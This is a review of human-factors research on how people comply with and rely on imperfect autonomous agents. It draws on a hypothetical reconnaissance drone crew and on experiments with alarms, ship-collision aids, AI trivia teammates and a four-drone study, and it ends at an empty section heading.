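# Human compliance with unreliable, fully autonomous agents

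## What compliance means when an agent takes no orders

Human compliance with machines is a subject in human factors research, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with equipment. Researchers ask when people follow a machine's signal, advice or request, and how this depends on how often the machine is right. Most of what they know comes from studies of devices that warn or recommend but leave the decision to a person, such as smoke detectors and route planners. They know much less about compliance with agents that make and carry out their own decisions, work with people as teammates, and sometimes make mistakes.

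A reconnaissance drone might have a crew of two, a software pilot and a human photographer, who need a sharp picture of each site on a list. The pilot chooses the next site, the height and the speed. It also sends the photographer short messages with the next site, the seconds remaining and the lens setting the height requires. If she doesn't have the camera ready in time, the crew misses the picture and doesn't get another chance. On one leg in five, the pilot mistakenly heads for a site that isn't on the list or flies too high for any lens to get a sharp picture. The photographer often suspects a mistake, but she has no controls to turn the drone around, and nothing she says changes its course.

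The scene is invented, but it shows that the ordinary question about such a crew, whether the photographer complies with the pilot, has no obvious meaning.

### The ten levels

Engineers commonly use a ten-step scale to describe how much authority a person and a computer each have. The scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out the version now in general use. The table paraphrases the scale as it appears in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with simulated drones.

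| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks |
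| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

At level 4, the software pilot would show one site on the photographer's screen and wait for her to enter that destination or a different one. At level 5, it would fly to the site once she pressed a key. At level 7, the drone would turn before she read the message, and she could still send it elsewhere if the designers had given her a control for that. At level 10, the drone would turn regardless of what she wanted.

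Levels 7 to 9 describe what the person learns after the computer has acted, but they don't specify what she can undo. Two systems could both be at level 7 even if only one had a button that reverses the action. For the study of compliance, that button matters more than the notification, so it needs its own name. An override is the human's power to stop, undo or replace what the agent does. A level-10 agent decides and acts by itself and ignores what the human wants or says, though it may still send messages, as the pilot in the scene does all day without reading any.

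A level of automation also has to refer to a particular function. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The software pilot is at level 10 for choosing and flying the route, while the camera work stays at level 1 because the photographer does all of it.

The ten-level scale measures only authority, so an agent at level 10 need not be clever. A crude program with a fixed flight plan and no receiver would be at level 10, as would a sophisticated one. By contrast, *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) cites a definition under which autonomous systems learn, evolve and permanently change what they can do.

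### Reliability and trust

Reliability is the share of cases in which the machine is right, and "imperfect" means anything below 100 per cent. The pilot's reliability is 80 per cent, but that figure doesn't distinguish between false alarms, in which the pilot calls for the camera when there is nothing to photograph, and misses, in which it arrives over a listed site without calling for the camera.

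Complying can be reasonable even when the pilot is wrong on one leg in five. Suppose the mission has 50 legs. A photographer who prepares the camera every time gets 40 pictures and wastes 10 preparations, while one who never prepares gets none. If she can't tell good legs from bad ones in advance, preparing every time is worthwhile as long as a picture is worth more than 1.25 times the effort of a preparation, because each preparation yields 0.8 of a picture on average. If she can tell them apart, she should prepare only for the good ones. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reports that most people keep using automation, and benefit from it, while its errors are predictable and stay at a steady rate of about 30 per cent or less. The pilot's 20 per cent error rate is within that limit, but those users could do the job themselves, and the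 photographer can't.

Kohn and colleagues follow Lee and See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. They place this attitude in a 1995 model of trust within organisations by Mayer and co-workers. In that model, trust leads to action only when it outweighs the risk the person perceives, and the action is a separate component called "risk-taking in relationship". Compliance belongs in that component because it is an action that trust can lead to.

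In experiments, people's trust in a system does not always match their compliance with it. Drnec and colleagues describe people who reported high trust in an automatic system but ran the process by hand, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly when they were busy. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe a study of a route planner that proposed redirecting a drone. When participants saw the planner's reason for the change, compliance doubled and was no longer correlated with trust.

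At level 10, behaviour is even weaker evidence of trust. The photographer may think the pilot incompetent and still have the camera ready on every leg, because she is certain to miss the picture if it isn't. Her punctuality would therefore reveal very little about her opinion of the pilot, and a questionnaire about that opinion would not reliably predict whether she is ready on time.

### Answering a signal and resting on silence

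The standard vocabulary for behaviour comes from work on warnings. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is the tendency to perform the action that an alert calls for, and reliance is the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alert. This idea had already appeared in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment with warning indicators.

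Suppose the photographer's console has a light that signals fog on the lens. She complies if she runs the lens heater when the light comes on, and she relies if she doesn't inspect her pictures for fog while the light is off. A person can do a lot of one and little of the other, and *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* tests how independent the two are. Both terms describe observable behavior. Drnec and colleagues point out that neither implies a psychological cause.

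Later researchers applied "compliance" and "reliance" to more than alarms. Kohn and colleagues record that compliance also covers accepting a recommendation, and reliance also covers leaving an automatic controller alone instead of correcting it or taking over. In this wider sense, reliance means not checking or acting because the machine is silent or is handling the matter.

Counting obedient acts is not enough to measure compliance, because the person might have done the same thing unprompted. Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, adopt a formula from research on reminders for clinicians. Write A for the required action, N for the condition that the action is necessary, and S for the presence of the warning system. People comply when

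P(A | N and S) > P(A | N and not S),

that is, when they take a necessary action more often with the system than without it. If the inequality runs the other way, the response is reactance. As a feeling, reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat, and it can lead people to do the opposite of what a machine asks. An agent that ignores its human partner might well provoke it.

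*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* also uses a baseline. Participants first worked unaided, and the researchers estimated each person's cut-off, the amount of evidence she needed before acting. They then estimated it again with the aid running, once for red cues (alarm) and once for green (no alarm). The shift from the unaided cut-off to the red-cue cut-off measures compliance, and the shift from the unaided cut-off to the green-cue cut-off measures reliance. According to Kohn and colleagues, some researchers count compliance only when the person had first made her own assessment and it differed from the machine's recommendation.

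### What remains to measure at level 10

All these methods assume that the machine offers something a person can accept or decline. At level 4, if the pilot suggests 50 sites and the photographer accepts 43, her compliance rate is 86 per cent. At level 10 the pilot suggests nothing, so the rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined rather than low.

Reliance, measured as not taking over, fails for a different reason. No photographer can take over from the pilot, so they all score 100 per cent, whether they are contented or furious.

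Kohn and colleagues list nine behavioural measures of trust in automation, but several don't apply here. Agreement with recommendations and the time a person takes to decide whether to accept one can't be measured. Neither can intervention or delegation, because the photographer can't take control from the pilot and has none to hand over. An observer could still record how often she verifies what the pilot is doing, how quickly she responds to events, how much money she would stake on the pilot in an investment game, and how well the crew scores overall. The list only partly fits this case because Kohn and colleagues compiled it for a single operator who supervises automation, which they explicitly distinguish from teams of humans and autonomous agents.

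However, the pilot has authority only over its own job. It cannot operate the camera or compel the photographer to do so. Three kinds of behaviour can be measured in her part of the work.

A person can comply with an agent that takes no orders by following its requests. Boos and colleagues define compliance with a robot as a change in behaviour that another party requested and the person was free to refuse. The person must also have perceived and understood the request, so a message that goes unnoticed counts as neither compliance nor noncompliance. Requests from an agent that takes no orders can meet this definition because the agent cannot enforce them. For example, when the autonomous pilot asks for a lens setting within forty seconds, the photographer can choose whether to provide it. An experimenter could establish a baseline by withholding the messages on some missions. If the photographer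 is ready on 46 of 50 legs with messages and 30 of 50 without, the messages changed what she did.

The total of 46 still needs breaking down by whether the pilot was right. One photographer might be ready on all 40 good legs and 6 of the 10 bad ones. Another might be ready on 36 good legs and all 10 bad ones. Both comply 92 per cent of the time, but the first filters out four of the pilot's errors, while the second filters out none and loses good pictures on four legs.

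The photographer can also adjust her own work to what the agent does without being asked. If the drone banks towards site 7 when she believes site 4 should come next, she may set the camera for site 7 straight away, or leave it set for site 4 and hope the drone goes there. The drone's movement acts as a signal, and Boos and colleagues include a robot's trajectory and speed among the cues to which people respond. An observer can record which site her settings match and how soon after the turn she changed them. But if site 7 is the only picture within reach, she may prepare for it out of necessity, so her doing so is weak evidence of adjustment. An experimenter therefore has to leave her some other worthwhile task, such as cataloguing earlier pictures or attempting a long-range shot of site 4, so that she gives something up by fitting in with the agent.

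Finally, she can refrain from working around the agent. Even without an override, she may still reach her goal by asking a second crew to cover site 4, working from a private flight plan, or reporting a false camera fault in the hope of confusing the pilot. Choosing not to use these options when she doubts the pilot is the closest thing to reliance that level 10 allows. Checking the drone's position against her own map is a milder sign of doubt. The measure is the number of workarounds relative to the number of opportunities for one.

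A person can show some of these behaviours and not others. A photographer might answer every message within seconds while quietly arranging for a second drone, and a study that recorded only her answers would report perfect compliance.

### A teammate that ignores its team

Lyons and colleagues contrast two machines that a military pilot might trust with his life. He uses an autopilot much as a passenger uses a lift, setting a heading instead of picking a floor. But he would recoil from a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his wingman, because he would have to give up control and believe that the drone would protect him. They argue that a machine is more like a teammate when it has a role in the team, its work and the human's are highly interdependent, and the two communicate. Autonomy alone is not enough. They describe a warehouse cart that chooses its own goals and steers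 round the workers but has no apparent social relationship with them.

The word "teammate" is therefore an awkward fit for an agent at level 10. Lyons and colleagues base their account of a good team on research on human groups, whose members share goals, signal their intentions, build a common understanding of the task and adjust to one another. An agent that ignores what people want can do at most part of this. The software pilot announces its intentions before the photographer needs to ask, as members of effective teams do, but it learns nothing of hers. Kohn and colleagues require only that humans and agents have distinct roles and depend on one another in their activities and outcomes. The pilot meets this criterion, so it can fairly be called "teammate-like".

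Even the thin criterion is hard to reconcile with level 10. If the pilot circles each site until it detects that the photographer has taken a picture, she can keep the drone there by not taking one. That gives her something close to a veto, though no designer gave her one. A strict level-10 pilot flies on whether or not she has taken the picture, although the mission's success still depends on her. It is a matter of judgement whether an agent still "ignores the human" if it disregards her orders but responds to her actions.

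### The claimed gap

Four features together define the case that research is said to have missed.

1. The agent acts without approval, and the people who work with it have no override.
2. Its reliability is imperfect, and people meet its errors in the course of the work.
3. It is a teammate, with a role of its own, and its work and the human's depend on each other.
4. Researchers measure people's compliance as behaviour: following its requests, fitting their work to its actions, or refraining from working around it.

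The drone crew at level 4 or 5 lacks the first feature, and so does the crew at level 7 if the photographer has a button that turns the drone round. A flawless pilot would lack the second. An autopilot that nobody can switch off would have the first feature but lack the third. A study that asked photographers how much they trusted the pilot but did not record what they did would lack the fourth.

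The claim is that no published study combines all four, and a single experiment that did would refute it. The study by Rebensky and colleagues is consistent with the claim, since they stopped at level 7 because they expected people to keep supervising drones for the foreseeable future, but it cannot show that every other study stopped short too.

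## The alarm and recommendation experiments

Experiments with machines that only warn or advise measure how people respond to a machine that is usually right and sometimes wrong. They can't show how people treat an agent that has already acted, so a study of level-10 agents would have to adapt these experiments' methods.

### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, reported in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 university students operate a simulated surveillance drone for 100 ten-second trials. The main task was to keep a drifting green circle centred on a cross-hair with a joystick. The students also had to check four photographs for people, who counted as threats, and pull the trigger if they saw one. They could see only one display at a time and each switch took half a second, so checking the photographs took time away from the tracking.

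On each trial, an aid announced "danger" or "safe", so participants could rely on it instead of working out the answer themselves. The researchers set in advance how many of these announcements would be wrong.

| Announcement | Threat present | No threat | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| "Safe" | 11 | 59 | 84% |

The aid was right on 80 out of 100 trials. The students did not know its reliability and had to estimate it from the feedback after each trial. They earned up to five points for correctly reporting a threat, with a deduction for slowness. They earned five points for correctly leaving the trigger alone and none for a mistake.

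Schuler and Yang computed two rates:

Blind compliance = P(report without checking | "danger")

Blind reliance = P(no report and no checking | "safe")

Compliance was "blind" if the student did not look at the photographs. For example, leaving a building as soon as a smoke detector goes off is blind compliance, while looking for smoke before leaving is verified compliance.

Most experiments in this field use the same basic design. Participants do a task with an aid of fixed reliability and give a simple response on each trial. The researchers know the right answer and compute a compliance rate from the results. Studies of automated cars that ask the driver to take the wheel use a version of this design too.

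Over the session, average blind compliance rose from 29 per cent in the first 25 trials to 54 per cent in the last 25, and blind reliance rose from 44 to 65 per cent. Both averages moved towards the share of announcements that were correct, but few individuals matched their behaviour to that share. By the last quarter, 31 of the 41 students complied blindly either more than 90 per cent of the time or less than 10 per cent, with almost equal numbers in each group.

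Going to an extreme can be sensible. If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, a person who follows every "danger" message is right 70 per cent of the time, while one who follows a random 70 per cent of them is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). The low extreme, which Schuler and Yang call "disuse", is harder to interpret, because a student with no blind compliance might be ignoring the alarms or might be making good use of them by checking the photographs after every one.

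Following the aid did not make the students better at finding threats. Their detection score stayed at about 100 points out of a possible 125 per quarter, roughly what they would have earned by obeying the aid every time. Their tracking score rose from 156 to 202, as they spent more time on the tracking display. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since no group worked without the aid.

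Schuler and Yang cite a review by Bliss (2003), which found that people were much more likely to follow every alarm when they could not verify individual ones. The photographer in the drone crew is often in that position, because she may not know whether a site is worth photographing until she gets there.

### False alarms and misses

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared two monitors of a drone's system health that were both 60 per cent reliable. One tended to give false alerts and the other tended to miss real faults. Other groups flew with a perfect monitor or with none, and the researchers tracked where the pilots looked.

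In Meyer's account of compliance and reliance, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, while misses should mainly reduce reliance. If Schuler and Yang had removed all nine false alarms from their aid, "danger" would have been right every time instead of 70 per cent of the time, but the accuracy of "safe" would have risen only from 84 to 86 per cent. A rational student would therefore have complied much more but relied on the aid about as much as before.

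People do not always keep compliance and reliance separate. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested 32 students and found that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both, while an aid prone to misses reduced only reliance. The false alarms also hurt overall performance more than the misses did. A likely reason is that false alarms are hard to overlook. The person stops working, looks for a fault and finds nothing, whereas she may never learn about a miss. Once she thinks the aid is poor, she also stops assuming that all is well when it is silent.

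*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and colleagues, 2017) found, as the theory predicts, that the rate of false alarms affected only compliance and the rate of misses affected only reliance. Its 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft with a signalling system that was 60 or 90 per cent reliable. Trust accounted for part of the link between false alarms and compliance, but the evidence was against it accounting for the link between misses and reliance. Because these results conflict with those of Dixon and colleagues, nobody can safely predict whether a new machine's false alarms will make people respond less well when it is silent. In both experiments, however, false alarms made people comply less.

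### Why an overall rate misleads

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, analysed data from 126 people who had to identify the one hostile ship among six on a screen. Each time a participant moved their own ship one step, the six ships moved too. Five followed independent courses, while the hostile ship either approached the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its moves. Every ship moved at random about a quarter of the time, so no single step was enough to identify the hostile one. After 5 to 35 moves, the participant had to name the hostile ship and say whether it was approaching or shadowing. From the sixth move onwards, an aid highlighted the ship that its algorithm ranked as most suspicious.

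The aid was right 87 per cent of the time, and participants agreed with it on 87 per cent of trials. This looks like perfect calibration. A person who accepted all the good advice and rejected all the bad would get exactly that compliance rate. But when the aid was wrong, participants still agreed with it 71 per cent of the time. It follows that they accepted about 89 per cent of its correct advice:

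(0.87 − 0.13 × 0.71) / 0.87 ≈ 0.89

The gap between participants' responses to good and bad advice was about 18 percentage points, when the ideal is 100. With the aid, they identified the ship and its behaviour correctly on 75 per cent of trials. In earlier studies of the same task, people without the aid were correct on about 50 per cent, so the aid helped, but participants would have done even better if they had always followed its advice.

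Some of the agreement behind the 71 per cent figure may also be coincidence. The aid used the same ship movements as the participant, so if she happened to sail in the same direction as a harmless patrol ship, both could mistake it for a shadower. Patton and colleagues did not ask participants for their own answer before the aid gave one, so they could not tell how many of these errors people would have made alone.

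Students treated correct and wrong advice even more similarly in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). The 72 students controlled a ship on a collision course while an aid advised them to turn left or right. The aid was wrong on 4 of the 32 trials that required a turn. Students followed 72 per cent of its correct turn advice and 68 per cent of its wrong advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

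The direction of the turn mattered much more. When the aid was correct, students followed 82 per cent of its recommendations to turn right but only 61 per cent of those to turn left. They had learned a navigation rule that favours passing behind the other ship, which usually means turning right. Some of their apparent compliance may therefore have come from following this rule rather than the aid.

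In a second experiment with 56 students, Pharmer and colleagues made the aid wrong on 8 of the 32 turns and put all the errors on the harder problems. This time the students followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, at 75 per cent and about 57 per cent, although a breakdown by turn direction in the same paper gives lower figures for the wrong advice, 46 and 54 per cent. The researchers had expected students to rely on the aid more as the problems got harder, but compliance fell from 81 per cent on the easiest problems to 64 per cent on the hardest, where the aid was wrong 41 per cent of the time. They think the students noticed the errors and lost trust. But difficulty and errors rose together by design, so the experiment can't fully separate a loss of trust in the aid from overconfidence on hard problems.

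### Trust is a weak guide to compliance

At the end of each session, Pharmer and colleagues asked students how much they had trusted the aid. In the first experiment, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in compliance that trust statistically explains, about 20 per cent in this case. The correlations in the second experiment were higher, at 0.59 and 0.67 in two groups, but even the higher one leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

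These figures are high for the field. Pharmer and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens (2024) that found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted a machine and how much they depended on it. Changing a machine's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as it affected behaviour.

Explanations can also raise trust without significantly changing compliance. Half of the participants in the hostile-ship task saw a line of text with the aid's reasons, such as the number of recent moves on which the highlighted ship had shadowed them. Their trust was higher, at 5.49 on a seven-point scale against 5.03 for the rest, but their compliance was not significantly different, at 88 and 86 per cent. By contrast, an explanation doubled compliance in the route-planner experiment that Lyons and colleagues describe, possibly because it added more information.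 Without an explanation, a drone operator can't see why a planner recommends a new route. In the ship task, participants could already see the ships' movements on the screen, and those who chose the right ship also named its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time.

A machine can also display how confident it is. Confidence ratings made no significant difference to compliance in the second collision experiment, but they increased it in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 272 people to predict whether strangers earned more than $80,000, and most of them had help from a statistical model that was 80 per cent accurate. Showing the model's confidence raised the odds that people would follow it by 35 per cent, compared with showing the prediction alone. The researchers had chosen the model's mistakes so that half came with high confidence and half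 with low. People who saw the ratings were less likely than those who saw only the prediction to follow the low-confidence mistakes, and more likely to follow the high-confidence ones. They still scored higher on average than people who worked alone, at 82.5 per cent against 78 per cent.

### How reliable an aid has to be

Researchers often repeat that an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time may be worse than no aid. Schuler and Yang put the limit at 70 per cent, while *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 70 to 75. Both take their figures from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments.

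Zhang and colleagues' own experiment supports the general idea. Students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, with an 82 per cent reliable aid, a 50 per cent reliable aid, or no aid. When they answered correctly, they were slower with the 50 per cent aid than with none. The 82 per cent aid did not make students significantly faster than no aid. An aid that is right half the time on a two-way choice carries no information, so the slowdown shows that useless advice can be a distraction. The experiment can't be used to locate the limit, because it did not test aids that were 65 or 70 per cent reliable.

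Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 participants from the analysis for getting most of the difficult trials wrong when the reliable aid misled them. They took these errors as a sign that the four had not been engaging with the task, but the four may have been the most compliant people in the sample.

A short calculation shows why a single limit can't apply to every task. Suppose that complying gains B when the aid is right and costs C when it is wrong, and that not complying yields zero. If p is the probability that the aid is right, complying is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is above zero when

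p > C / (B + C).

If a mistake loses three times as much as a success gains, so that B = 1 and C = 3, the aid must be right more than 75 per cent of the time to be worth following. The threshold falls to 50 per cent if the loss and gain are equal, and to 25 per cent if the loss is a third of the gain. It can therefore be reasonable to run from a fire alarm that is usually false, because an unnecessary trip downstairs is such a small loss.

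The p in the formula is the chance that a particular message is right, which can differ from the aid's overall reliability. Schuler and Yang's aid was 80 per cent reliable, but its "danger" messages were right only 70 per cent of the time. With B = 1 and C = 3, the threshold is 75 per cent, so a student who went by the overall figure would obey the alarms even though they fall below it. The students' actual scoring made the stakes about equal, so the alarms were worth following.

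The rule also assumes that the alternative to complying is worth nothing, but people can often judge for themselves, so an aid's value depends on their accuracy without it as well as on its own. Participants who predicted incomes without help were right 78 per cent of the time. An aid with 80 per cent accuracy could add little to that, and those who saw only its predictions scored 79 per cent. The aid in the ship task was only somewhat more reliable, at 87 per cent, but it made a large difference because people did so badly alone.

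When an agent has already acted, the zero in the rule is wrong for a different reason. Suppose the software pilot has turned towards site 7 and asks the photographer for a new lens setting. If she complies and site 7 is on the list, the crew gains a picture worth 1. If she complies and site 7 is not on the list, the crew ends up 3 worse off. But 2 of those 3 are wasted flying time, which the crew loses whatever she does, so refusing saves only the effort of preparation, worth 1.

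Write D for the part of the loss that the agent's mistake causes regardless of her response. Refusing is then worth −(1 − p)D instead of zero, and she should comply when

p > (C − D) / (B + C − D).

With B = 1, C = 3 and D = 2, the threshold drops from 75 to 50 per cent. If refusing would also cause damage when the pilot is right, the threshold drops further. If she can save nothing by refusing, D equals C and the threshold is zero, so she should comply even if the pilot is rarely right. An experimenter would have to work out how much she could still save by refusing before drawing conclusions from her compliance.

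### Agents that recommend and agents that answer

Many studies call their machines agents or teammates although the machines only give advice. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan and colleagues, 2008) tested 60 command-and-control teams, each with one human operator and two "cognitive agents", in six ten-minute scenarios involving battlefield threats. The setup resembles the drone crew, except that the agents only made recommendations. The researchers counted how often operators accepted or corrected the inappropriate ones. Experienced operators accepted significantly fewer of these, and knowing about the agents' reliability also affected how well operators corrected mistakes. An operator who can correct the machine before anything happens works at about level 4 on the ten-step scale, whatever the machine is called. The same is true when experimenters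 present a recommendation as coming from a teammate of a certain rank.

Recent studies of language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly keep this arrangement. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. On bonus questions, the human players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer. Because the researchers recorded the first answer, they could tell whether players had changed their minds or had already agreed with the AI, which was not possible in the ship experiment.

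The humans' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time and their final answers 82 per cent. Teams replaced a correct answer with a wrong AI answer in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where they could have done so, and failed to replace a wrong answer with a correct AI answer in 3.9 per cent.

These error rates are far lower than those in the ship experiment, but they measure something narrower. When teams had no answer or little confidence in one, which was about half the time, they adopted an AI answer in 96 per cent of cases. The AI was correct in 73 per cent of those cases, so teams must have accepted many wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer did not count as over-reliance if the team had no correct answer to give up, so the rate of compliance with wrong advice would have been much higher.

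The AI teammates could also make a human mistake harder to correct. When one of the two repeated the team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the correct answer more often, in 64.5 per cent of cases. Confidence scores were little help in disagreements, since teams that followed them were right about half the time. But players learned from experience. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the rounds.

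People can also decide whether to use a machine before they see what it produces. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to the bids.

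The bids fell much less than the expected value of using the tool. At success rates of 90, 70 and 50 per cent, a chance at 50 cents is worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average. People who had seen one failure bid far below 45 cents, while people who had seen five bid close to 25. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's. Still, the result resembles the meta-analysis's finding that behaviour responds weakly to reliability.

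In another part of the trivia tournaments, the AI systems acted without approval. On "tossup" questions, a moderator reads out a series of clues, and any human or AI player can interrupt with an answer. A wrong interruption costs the team five points and bars it from that question. The AIs were wrong in 29 per cent of their interruptions and the humans in 20 per cent. Teammates could not take back an AI's answer, but between questions they could mute the AI for the rest of the game. One team did so immediately after its AI answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka", at 90 per cent confidence.

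The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. Yet 73 per cent of the muting decisions came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost the team points. These figures measure how quickly people withdraw authority from an agent that makes mistakes, not whether they comply with an agent whose authority they can't withdraw. Without a mute button, a team that distrusted its AI could only have worked around it, for example by interrupting earlier to answer first.

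## A four-drone experiment that stopped at level 7

In the trivia tournaments, an AI could answer without approval, and its teammates could only mute it afterwards. Rebensky and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with four simulated drones on a reconnaissance mission, and compared it with three others that gave the drones less authority. They also explained why they stopped at level 7, which helps show why there is so little research on level-10 agents.

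### The mission

The drones flew themselves along separate paths through a simulated desert settlement, and the participant had to find a route without enemy soldiers for a supply convoy. One screen showed the live view from each drone, and the other showed a map and a list of the targets the drones had photographed. Each target needed a label (friendly, enemy or neutral), and the four conditions differed in how much of the labelling the drones did.

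In the manual condition, the participant labelled every target herself. Rebensky and colleagues place this condition at level 1, but that level fits only the labelling, because the drones searched for targets in every condition. In the advice condition (level 4), she saw a drone's suggestion, such as a message that the drone Maverick "thinks" the target is friendly, then chose a label from a menu and confirmed it. In the consent condition (level 5), the menu was already set to the drone's label, so she only had to confirm or change it. In the veto condition (level 7), the drone labelled the target and moved it to a list of solved targets. She could open the list and change a label, but the mission continued even if she never looked.

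"Veto" is a confusing name for this last condition. On the ten-level scale, a veto comes before the action, at level 6, but these drones put their labels on the map without waiting for a possible veto. Participants who disagreed with a label could then correct it at any time until the mission ended.

The researchers built four errors into each mission. The drones flew past two of the 26 targets without photographing them, and they mislabelled two of the 24 they did photograph. They were therefore about 92 per cent reliable at both finding and labelling targets, and the researchers told participants to expect roughly 90 per cent. Counting both kinds of error, the drones found and correctly labelled 22 of the 26 targets, or 85 per cent. Participants could take pictures themselves if they thought a drone had missed a target.

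Forty-nine people completed the study, and each flew a five-minute mission in each of the four conditions, in varying order. The analysis covers 41 of them, because the researchers removed two for limited English and six as outliers on trust ratings and on the number of pictures they took themselves. Those six might have been among the most informative participants for a study of compliance, since a person who takes every picture herself is working around the drones.

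### What changed as the drones took over

| | Manual (1) | Advice (4) | Consent (5) | Veto (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Chose a wrong route | 4 people | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants got more targets right, with less work and less stress, in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual and advice conditions. On these measures, consent did not differ significantly from veto, nor manual from advice. Advice saved participants little effort because they still had to study each picture and pick a label.

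The accuracy figures look less impressive when compared with what the drones would have achieved alone. A participant who did nothing in the veto condition would have finished with the drones' own 22 correct targets. If the scores count all 26 targets, the actual average of 88.5 per cent is about 23 correct targets, so participants corrected, on balance, about one in four of the drones' errors.

Participants left more wrong labels uncorrected as the drones' authority rose, with the most in the veto condition, where they also found the fewest missed targets. Elsewhere in the paper, Rebensky and colleagues report that participants corrected the most labels in the consent condition. That doesn't fit a steady decline from advice to veto, but in both accounts participants corrected the fewest under veto. Rebensky and colleagues think people became complacent once the drones were filing their own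 decisions.

But an uncorrected label means something different in each condition. In the advice condition, the participant read the wrong suggestion and then chose that label herself. In the consent condition, she pressed a button to accept it. In the veto condition, she may have examined the picture and agreed with the drone, which is compliance, or never opened the picture, which is reliance. The simulator flagged every target a participant opened, so a future experiment of this kind could distinguish the two.

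Trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers also counted the pictures that participants took themselves, as a behavioural sign of distrust, and participants took the most in the advice condition. This evidence is weak, because the overall test of trust ratings and pictures together narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The count is also hard to interpret. Participants knew the drones missed about one target in ten, so taking extra pictures was a sensible precaution, and the researchers suspect that people in the manual condition were too busy to take many.

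Even so, the manual camera is the most useful part of this experiment for studying level 10, because it let participants work around the drones without giving the drones any instructions. If an experimenter removed the button for changing labels, people could still take their own pictures, and the number they took would still vary with their doubts about the drones.

Participants rated the consent condition the most effective, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the advice condition. One participant in the veto condition complained, "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing", despite being able to change any label on the map. An override therefore isn't always enough to make people feel in control.

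It is also doubtful that participants saw the drones as teammates. Their ratings of how much the team coordinated its activities were almost the same in every condition, and 10 to 20 per cent of the answers were missing. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that people may have skipped the question because the drones still felt like tools.

### Why the researchers stopped there

Rebensky and colleagues left out levels 8 and above because they expected drones to be "supervised by the human for the foreseeable future". They drew on a 2014 review by Chen and Barnes of military work with multiple robots. Chen and Barnes argued that the human operator should supervise the agents and keep the final decision, because stress and heavy workloads make mistakes likely and the operator will probably bear the responsibility for them.

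This is a forecast about how armed forces will use drones. It doesn't imply that people's behaviour at higher levels would be uninteresting or impossible to measure. It also doesn't clearly rule out every level above 7, since an operator could still supervise a level-8 computer by asking it often what it had done. The forecast is a much better reason for leaving out level 10 than level 8.

### How rare highly autonomous teammates are

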